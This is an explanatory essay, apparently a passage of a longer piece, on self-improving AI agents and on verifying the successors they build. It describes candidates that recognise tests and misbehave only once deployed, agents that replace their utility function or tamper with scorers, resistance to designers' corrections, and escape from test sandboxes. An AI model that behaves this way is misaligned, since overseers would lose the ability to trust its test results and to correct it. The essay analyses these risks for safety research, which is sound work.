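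Wang and colleagues also measured how well each system's way of choosing parents predicted the best score among a program's descendants, using a correlation in which 1 would mean perfect prediction. They compared their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, another coding agent that edits itself. For their own system, they calculated the estimate from other branches of the clade, so that it didn't include the best descendant's own results.

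| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These figures give more weight to programs with more tests behind their estimates. Without the weights, the new estimate has a much smaller lead on SWE-bench, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, its correlation rises to 0.87.

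The two older systems provide a direct check on the reply in the forum thread. Agents that did better on coding tasks tended to have better descendants, but the correlation was weak, even though editing an agent is itself a coding task. The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because scores based on a few dozen tasks are partly luck, which lowers the measured correlation.

With up to 800 tests allowed for each system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 40.0% to 56.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, which is two fewer tasks solved. SICA reached 50.0%, but repeated errors stopped it after 360 tests. On Polyglot, all three started at 20.3%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine finished at 30.5%, the Darwin Gödel Machine at 27.1% and SICA at 25.4%.

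The difference in computing time is clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231 and 2,385. Some of this reduction comes from running edits and tests in parallel without making them wait for each other, which is unrelated to the use of clades.

In a longer run of 8,000 tests, the system improved an agent from 53.2% to 61.4% on the full set of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Wang and colleagues then tried this agent on SWE-bench tasks outside that set. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. A leading human-designed agent with the same language model solved 39.6%, one task fewer than the improved agent.

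A new candidate's clade contains only itself, so the estimate is just the candidate's own test score. The system can learn more about a line only by producing more descendants, which is practical when the old programs stay in an archive and any of them can be the next parent. An agent that has to hand over control to a single successor can see that successor's descendants beforehand only in a simulation, and it again has to decide when to stop simulating.

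### Skill at a task and skill at self-modification

The connection could be weaker still for agents whose tasks don't involve programming. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that writes poetry. Writing better poems wouldn't necessarily make it better at editing its own code. They argue that the Darwin Gödel Machine could get better at self-improvement partly because its test tasks and its edits both required programming.

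Their alternative, a *hyperagent*, is a single program with two parts. The *task agent* performs the given task, and the *meta agent* edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. The language model, the tests and the method of choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

In one task, the program had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it had to write a reward function, the formula from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The programs practised on making the robot walk, and in the final test they had to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median score over five runs on test tasks the programs hadn't seen.

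| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Letting the meta agent change made a clear difference. The hyperagents also scored higher than the version people had adapted to these tasks, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the hyperagents' score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

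The zeros exaggerate the improvement on paper decisions. The first agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format. Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean its language model couldn't judge papers. Part of what the hyperagents learned was how to give answers the scorer could read.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the ability to produce better programs separately from the ability to do the task. They took hyperagents from the finished runs and gave them an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to produce better task agents, without changing itself. Its score was the improvement of the best task agent it produced over the one it started with.

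| Parts taken from the earlier run | Median improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. During the earlier runs, the hyperagents had written code to track scores over time and to store notes for later generations, both of which help with any task that has a score. According to one note, generation 55 had judged papers fairly accurately but too harshly, and its critical reasoning could be combined with the better balance of generation 64.

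This is close to the test that the commenter in the EURISKO thread thought impossible, because it measures how well one program builds others and uses tasks with known answers. But the meta agent stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have written a better meta agent. The first task agent's answers also failed grading because of their format, so the meta agent may have gained much of the 0.62 by fixing that format.

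Zhang and colleagues also ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, with the meta agent free to change. The final score was 0.640 when starting from the earlier hyperagents and 0.610 when starting from scratch, but the difference wasn't significant. They say their results don't yet establish self-improvement that speeds itself up.

### Small risks over many generations

We can quantify Yudkowsky's worry about accumulating risks with the formula for rare failures in test runs. If each change independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful change is 0.1% after 1,000 changes, about 10% after 100,000 and 63% after a million. The cumulative risk would be lower if the individual risks had a common source. For example, if all the harm depended on one unlikely flaw in the simulator, a million changes might be hardly more dangerous than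 one.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates how many good changes an agent gives up if it limits this total risk with an error budget. The agent measures each proposed change and uses the result to accept or reject it. Safe changes tend to measure higher than unsafe ones, but the two groups overlap.

Suppose the measurements of safe changes and unsafe changes each form a bell curve, and the centres of the curves are one standard deviation apart. If the agent is strict enough to accept only one unsafe change in a million, it will accept only about 87 safe changes in a million. If it faced a million unsafe proposals, it would still have a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

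In general, let $\delta_n$ be the chance of accepting an unsafe change at step $n$, and $a_n$ the chance of accepting a safe one. Scrivens uses the inequality

$$a_n\le C\,\delta_n^{\beta},$$

where $C$ and $\beta<1$ depend on how much the groups overlap. For overlapping bell curves like these, if $\delta_n$ falls as fast as $1/n^2$, the chances $a_n$ add up to a finite number, so the agent will almost certainly stop accepting changes at some point. The budget that gives test number $k$ an allowance of $\delta/(k(k+1))$ falls at this rate. Some slower schedules escape this conclusion and still keep the total risk finite, but the expected number of accepted improvements then grows very slowly.

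The argument assumes that the overlap never shrinks. If the overlap comes from noise in the test scores, the agent can reduce it with more test runs. Averaging 25 independent measurements would put the centres five standard deviations apart, and an equally strict agent would then accept about 600,000 of every million safe changes. More runs don't help if the harm occurs only in cases that the tests never include.

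Scrivens's own solution is to prove that each change is safe. One such rule accepts any change to a network's weights that is too small to make its behaviour unsafe. In a trial with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the rule accepted 35% of safe changes. But the guarantee in that trial depended on an unproven estimate of how sharply the network's behaviour could change.

### When a program can represent too much

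A chain of changes can also remove an agent's guarantee that it will learn correctly from data. *Capacity* measures how many different patterns a learning program can fit. One version, the *VC dimension*, is the size of the largest set of data points that the program can label yes or no in every possible combination.

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* describes an agent that classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree $d$ can produce every labelling of $d+1$ points. Suppose the agent raises the degree by one whenever this improves its fit to the data. Each step looks like progress, but once the degree reaches 99, the agent can fit any labels on 100 examples, even labels chosen by coin toss. A perfect fit then gives no reason to expect correct answers on other numbers.

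The main theorem concerns the guarantee that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough, whatever distribution they come from. A self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of *all* the classifiers its changes could ever lead to has finite VC dimension.

If the limit is $K$, then for every classifier in the set at once, the error on $m$ examples differs from the true error by at most about $\sqrt{K/m}$, ignoring constant factors. If there is no limit, then for any $m$ there are $2m$ points on which the agent can fit every labelling. If those labels are coin tosses, the $m$ it sees give no information about the rest, so it will get about half of the unseen points wrong. More data doesn't solve this, because the same argument applies to a larger $m$.

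Limiting each program separately isn't enough. Suppose each program in the chain represents one fixed classifier, so its VC dimension is zero. If the agent can reach any classifier by choosing its next program, it can still fit every set of labels.

The paper proposes that the agent accept a new classifier only if it belongs to a family of limited capacity that the designer fixed before looking at the validation data. The new classifier must also make fewer errors on those data than the current one, by a margin large enough to cover sampling error plus a real improvement of at least $\tau$. The agent can reuse the same validation data for every change, because the allowance for sampling error covers the whole family. The rule also limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 30%, the best classifier in the family has an error of 10%, and $\tau$ is one percentage point, the agent can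 accept at most 20 changes.

These guarantees hold only while the agent can't weaken the rule. If the agent can edit the rule, its edits need a checker too, which leads to a regress like that of Goertzel's evaluators. The paper suggests fixing the rule permanently, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit to preserve the capacity limit, but doesn't claim to solve the regress.

The theorem is also about the worst case. Large neural networks often learn well with far more capacity than the theorem allows, because real data have patterns that suit them. Exceeding every limit therefore removes the guarantee but doesn't make failure certain. The theorem also assumes that the examples come independently from one unchanging distribution, while an agent that acts in the world may change the data it later encounters.

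If a program rewrites its own code, limiting its length is enough to limit its capacity. There are fewer than $2^{\ell+1}$ programs of at most $\ell$ bits, and a set of that size has a VC dimension of at most $\ell$. But a one-megabyte limit still allows a VC dimension of up to 8 million, so the agent could need many millions of examples before the guarantee became useful.

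## Why a good test record can mislead

With fresh test environments, enough runs and a strict error budget, an agent can limit its chance of accepting a candidate that scores no better in its simulator. But the successor will work outside the simulator, where conditions may differ and its actions have real effects. A high score can also come from a fault in the scorer, or from a candidate that behaves well only during tests.

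### When the simulated world differs from the real one

Suppose a new candidate for the parcel company sends more vans along a riverside road. On dry days this saves time, and the candidate scores 0.04 more than the current planner. On wet days the road floods, and the candidate scores 0.06 less. If a share $w$ of days are wet, its mean advantage is

$$0.04(1-w)-0.06w=0.04-0.10w.$$

| Share of wet days | Candidate's mean advantage | Better planner |
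|---|---|---|
| 20% (simulator) | 0.02 | candidate |
| 40% | 0 | neither |
| 60% (real autumn) | −0.02 | current planner |

The company built the simulator from summer records, in which 20% of days were wet. The candidate plans better in those conditions, so the agent accepts it. In autumn 60% of days are wet, and the candidate is the worse planner. More tests wouldn't have prevented the mistake. After 10,000 simulated days, the agent would know the candidate's summer advantage to within about 0.001 and still be wrong about autumn.

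A similar error could make the faster planner $Q$ look better when it is actually worse. If days with a closed bridge and full vans occurred once in 10,000 simulated days but once in 1,000 real ones, $Q$ would be better by 0.01 in simulation but worse by 0.08 in reality.

An agent that knows how the real days differ can correct the result without new tests. Let $p_{\text{sim}}(e)$ and $p_{\text{real}}(e)$ be the probabilities of environment $e$ in the simulator and in reality, and let $\Delta(e)$ again be the difference in score. Then

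$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\Delta]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\!\left[\Delta(e)\,\frac{p_{\text{real}}(e)}{p_{\text{sim}}(e)}\right].$$

Each simulated wet day now counts three times and each dry day half, which gives the correct answer of −0.02. If the agent doesn't know how wet the autumn will be, it can still work out that the candidate breaks even when 40% of days are wet. It could also use the candidate on dry days and keep the current planner for wet ones.

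Reweighting the test days fails if the simulator never produces a kind of day that really occurs. If the riverside road never floods in the simulator, the route along it saves time on every test day, and no weighting of those days will reveal the problem. The agent can compare the simulator with records of real deliveries, but those records often contain little about whatever a candidate does differently from the current planner. In this case, the current planner rarely used the riverside road, so there are few records of its conditions.

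The mismatch can also be between two pieces of software. In the AIDE² experiment, small programs lost their speed gains when they ran inside a larger program.

### When selection favours faults in the scorer

Fresh tests protect the agent from a lucky score, but not from a scorer that makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a candidate's score is $V+B$, where $V$ is its true quality and $B$ is whatever the scorer wrongly adds. If both vary independently among the candidates, along bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_B$, then a candidate that scores $s$ points above the average is really better by an average of

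$$s\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_B^2}.$$

Early in a search, the candidates may differ widely in quality. If $\sigma_V$ is 10 and $\sigma_B$ is 5, a lead of 10 points reflects a real advantage of about 8. Later, when all the candidates are good, $\sigma_V$ may fall to 2. The same lead then reflects a real advantage of about 1.4, and most of the rest comes from the scorer's mistakes.

In July 2026, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues reported that a long search with a fixed evaluator stalled once the programs were strong, because they all scored about the same. The choice of evaluator can also decide which program wins. Iacob and colleagues cite two coding benchmarks from 2026. DeepSWE, whose tasks are rewritten so that models can't have memorised them, favours OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while FrontierCode, which tests whether a project could adopt the code, favours Anthropic's Claude.

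The *Red Queen Gödel Machine* improves its evaluators along with the programs they evaluate. "Red Queen" refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species must keep evolving just to keep up with each other. The system chooses parents by their clades, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. It divides the search into *epochs*, and the evaluators stay fixed within each one so that all the programs face the same standard.

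At the end of an epoch, the system compares each evaluator with challengers from the search. It tests them all on a fixed set of real examples with known answers and ranks them by a cautious lower estimate of their accuracy. A challenger with nine right answers out of ten can therefore lose to an evaluator with 85 out of 100. But in the simplified code that Iacob and colleagues publish, the highest estimate wins, so a challenger tested on the same number of examples as the current evaluator can replace it with just one more right answer.

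When the system replaces its evaluator, it erases every score the old one gave and ranks the programs again. In a control run that kept the old scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking. Rescoring takes extra tests, so the system allows replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 tests and so on. In a search of 1,000 tests, rescoring everything at these points would take about 1,000 more tests, compared with about 500,000 if it happened after every test.

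The largest gains came from programs that write research papers, a task with no simple test. Four reviewing programs judged the papers. The table shows the percentage each accepted and the length of the search in *tokens*, the pieces of text that a language model processes.

| Writer developed with | Search tokens | Sakana AI's reviewer | Hyperagent reviewer | Hyperagent reviewer, clade search | Red Queen reviewer | Mean |
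|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed evaluator | 42.5 million | 1 | 12 | 64 | 10 | 21.8 |
| Changing evaluators | 44.6 million | 2 | 43 | 81 | 29 | 38.8 |
| Changing evaluators, longer search | 221.8 million | 5 | 40 | 86 | 31 | 40.5 |

Even without the system's own reviewer, the mean acceptance rate rises from about 26% to 42% at nearly the same search length. Searching five times as long added less than two percentage points. But all four reviewers are programs, so the table doesn't show that the papers are better science. One reviewer accepted 81% of a writer's papers and another accepted 2% of the same writer's papers, so at least one must be a poor measure of quality.

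In coding, where tests already exist, adding a learned reviewer produced a higher pass rate on held-out tasks with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens than the best earlier method. The results on mathematical proofs were mixed. The best program averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 3.73 with a fixed evaluator and 4.07 for a human-designed system. But the human-designed system got full marks on 55.0% of problems, while the best program did so on 48.3%. The search that produced the best program was also about four times as long as the one with the fixed evaluator, so the changing evaluators may not account for all of its gain.

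The system can also use a scorer's known mistakes as training material. Some reviewers accepted machine-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded the next reviewer for rejecting them. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done badly on the fixed examples, so the search selected one that treats the two kinds of paper more alike.

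The fixed examples prevent an endless chain of evaluators judging other evaluators, but they also limit what the system can learn to measure. If the examples contain no flooded roads, a new evaluator gets no credit for noticing them. The searches were also short, and Iacob and colleagues describe the results as early.

### When a candidate can recognise a test

A candidate that can tell a test from real work could behave well until it becomes the successor. Suppose a candidate recognises a test with probability $d$, and misbehaves with probability $b$ when it doesn't recognise one. To have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave, the agent needs about

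$$\frac{3}{b(1-d)}$$

runs. If $b$ is 10%, that means 30 runs for a candidate that never recognises a test and 3,000 for one that recognises 99% of them. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that training models not to act covertly also made them more likely to recognise that they were being tested.

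The forum post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017) compares choosing a successor with cooperating with another AI. In both cases, an agent has to rely on a program too complex for it to understand fully. One commenter pointed out that a stranger can send fake source code, whereas an agent that builds its own successor in a virtual machine can see the successor's exact code, though it may still be unable to work out what that code will do.

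Another commenter thought testing a redesigned successor in simulation was risky, because a superior program could break out. The reply was that the original program has a large advantage, since it controls the simulation and can start the successor with no memory of anything outside. Only an extreme difference in intelligence would overcome that advantage.

But the commenter who made this argument acknowledged that most of the goals we would want a successor to have concern the real world, so it is hard to give it those goals without telling it anything about the world. The parcel planner, for example, has to know about roads and customers. The commenter suggested that some values might be basic enough to express in pure mathematics. The first commenter agreed that people might contain an AI of roughly human ability, for instance by clearing its memory before each task, but not a superintelligent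 one.

The agent can also make tests look more like work. It could give the candidate each morning's real orders and throw away the routes it returns, while the current planner directs the vans. The candidate would have no clue in the orders to tell it whether its routes will be used. Suppose a candidate that plans ahead gains $g$ by misbehaving at work and loses $l$ if it misbehaves in a test. If a share $q$ of the days that look alike to it are tests, misbehaving is worthwhile only if

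$$(1-q)\,g>q\,l.$$

With 999 tests for every working day, $g$ has to be more than 999 times $l$. This deters a candidate that would gain a little each day, but perhaps not one that could take permanent control the first time. Such testing also works only for tasks where the candidate can't see the effects of its actions. A planner that follows the vans during the day will notice in a test that they aren't on its routes.

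If the successor is ordinary code, the agent can also use symbolic execution, which can sometimes find a branch that checks for signs of a test and then changes the program's behaviour. A neural network may have no such branch to find, because the same behaviour may be spread over millions of weights.

### When a change alters the goal

A change can also alter what the program is trying to achieve. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study when an agent would choose such a change. Each action in their model combines something the agent does in the world with the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. To make the problem as hard as possible, they assume the agent can make any modification at any time.

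Let $u_t$ be the agent's utility function at time $t$, which gives each step between 0 and 1, and let $h_k$ be the history up to step $k$. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k).$$

A chess program that enters its moves as text might find a bug that also lets it enter commands. It could then replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent considers this the best possible move, because its total utility is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, the maximum, whether it wins or loses. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might afterwards care only about surviving, to prevent anyone from changing the function back.

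An *ignorant* agent uses its current function $u_t$ throughout, but predicts the future as if its policy would stay the same however it modified itself. All modifications therefore look equally good to it, and it may damage itself by accident.

A *realistic* agent also uses $u_t$, and it predicts what it would do after the modification:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k).$$

The agent predicts that a player who is always satisfied will play badly, so it leaves its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's first policy is optimal by this measure, every policy it later adopts acts just as well by the original utility function in all the situations that arise. If a new policy would act worse after some observation, adopting it would have a lower expected utility than keeping the old one, because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability.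 An optimal agent therefore won't adopt it.

Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal agent leaves itself unmodified. The new theorem covers every optimal agent, including one that chooses at random between equally good options. The utility function doesn't have to penalize self-modification, so the agent can still modify itself to run faster.

The same principle applies to an agent that tests its candidates. Suppose a parcel planner counts a parcel as delivered when it leaves the depot, so it loads the vans quickly but sends them out on poor routes.

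| Program | Score by the current goal | Score by the candidate's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Current planner | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Candidate | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Each program scores higher than the other when judged by its own goal. If each reports its own success, the candidate wins by 1.00 to 0.80. The agent therefore has to score both programs by its current goal, which gives the current program 0.80 and the candidate 0.60, and reject the candidate. The Red Queen Gödel Machine does something similar when it replaces an evaluator, judging the change by fixed examples.

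The theorem describes an ideal agent that knows the consequences of every modification. An agent with a limited set of tests can accept a candidate whose goal differs from its own, if the difference doesn't affect behaviour in any test. The new program will then judge all later candidates by the new goal.

The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with its observations. The chess program might leave its utility function unchanged but alter the program that reports who won. If the original utility function is wrong, a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. The agent might also remove its tendency to explore or to keep learning what people want, if that raises its expected utility under the current function.

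### When a test run does harm

An agent can prove facts about a dangerous program without running it, but to test the program, the agent has to let it act. Losses in a simulation do no real harm as long as the program can't affect anything outside the simulation.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The tests were meant to show what the models could do, but running them caused harm.

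Choosing test cases by logical analysis saves computing time, but a candidate that fails during a test can still cause real damage. To find a fault by testing, the agent has to make the candidate fail at least once, whether that takes 300 targeted runs or 300,000 random ones. If each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing real damage, an agent that exposes the faults of 1,000 harmful candidates this way should expect about one real accident.

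Proof may be more useful for the sandbox than for the candidates. The sandbox can be a small program that rarely changes, and a proof that nothing inside can send messages out would cover every candidate, including those the agent can't understand. But the proof applies only to the sandbox as described. If someone connects the test machine to the wrong network, a candidate can get out even though the proof is still valid. People therefore also have to check the equipment itself and start with candidates that have few permissions.

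### Must some changes be right the first time?

In 2018, contributors to LessWrong debated whether an AI that repeatedly improves itself needs *zero-shot reasoning*, the ability to get something new and complicated right on the first attempt. Mathematicians can already do this in a limited way, because a computer can check a proof however original it is. Supporters of zero-shot reasoning wanted a similar way to check whether the reasoning behind real-world plans is sound, though they didn't expect certainty.

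The main argument is that careful people overlook whole classes of problem. A plan might have 20 parts that must all work, each with an apparent 99.9% chance of success, so the plan should succeed 98% of the time. But if three of the parts really have only an 80% chance, because of cases nobody considered, the plan succeeds only about half the time. Thinking harder may not help if the same people keep overlooking the same cases.

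A critic replied that bad changes usually make a program less effective rather than making it do something completely different. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had a bug that penalised it for reaching level 25, and it still played well. An AI could test each change in a copy of itself, on problems where it expects the change to help or harm, and undo whatever goes wrong.

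The supporters asked what would happen if a change affected the part of the program that notices mistakes. EURISKO, Lenat's self-improving program, sometimes disabled itself, and its programmer had to notice and restart it. A change might also alter the AI's standards, so that its later self would see nothing to correct. The critic thought a capable AI would foresee this, just as a sensible person would study a tool for altering the human mind before using it. One supporter doubted that an AI would understand the danger before it could modify itself, and both sides agreed that this was central to their disagreement.

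They also disagreed about *daemons*, parts of a program that do their job well to gain influence and then pursue aims of their own. The supporters hoped that an AI able to verify its own code could keep daemons out. The critic answered that daemons can arise even in Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method with very strong mathematical guarantees, so guarantees alone may not prevent them. The main supporter replied that he worried about a different kind, which arises because a real AI is part of the world it reasons about.

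The supporter accepted that the first highly capable AI systems probably wouldn't need zero-shot reasoning. He was thinking of an AI that does the equivalent of millions of years of human thought within hours. He saw about an 85% chance that we need a formal account of such reasoning before we can know that it is safe. The critic doubted that progress would be so sudden, and expected people to have help from earlier AI systems and to keep correcting the later ones.

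Shah (2018) raised a similar possibility in *Alignment Newsletter #13*. People are fairly good at keeping each other in check without a deep understanding of how human minds work, and perhaps they could keep doing this with AI systems as the systems gradually become more powerful. He was unsure, and accepted that the argument for deeper understanding holds for an AI vastly more intelligent than humans.

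The critic's case for cautious trial is good when a bad change shows up in the tests and the agent can still undo it. It is weak when the change is to the scorer or to the routine that undoes changes, because the agent would be using the altered part to judge the alteration. An agent can avoid some of these cases by keeping the old scorer running outside the candidate's control. But it can't safely test whether its sandbox will hold a dangerous program by running one, so the sandbox has to work the first time.
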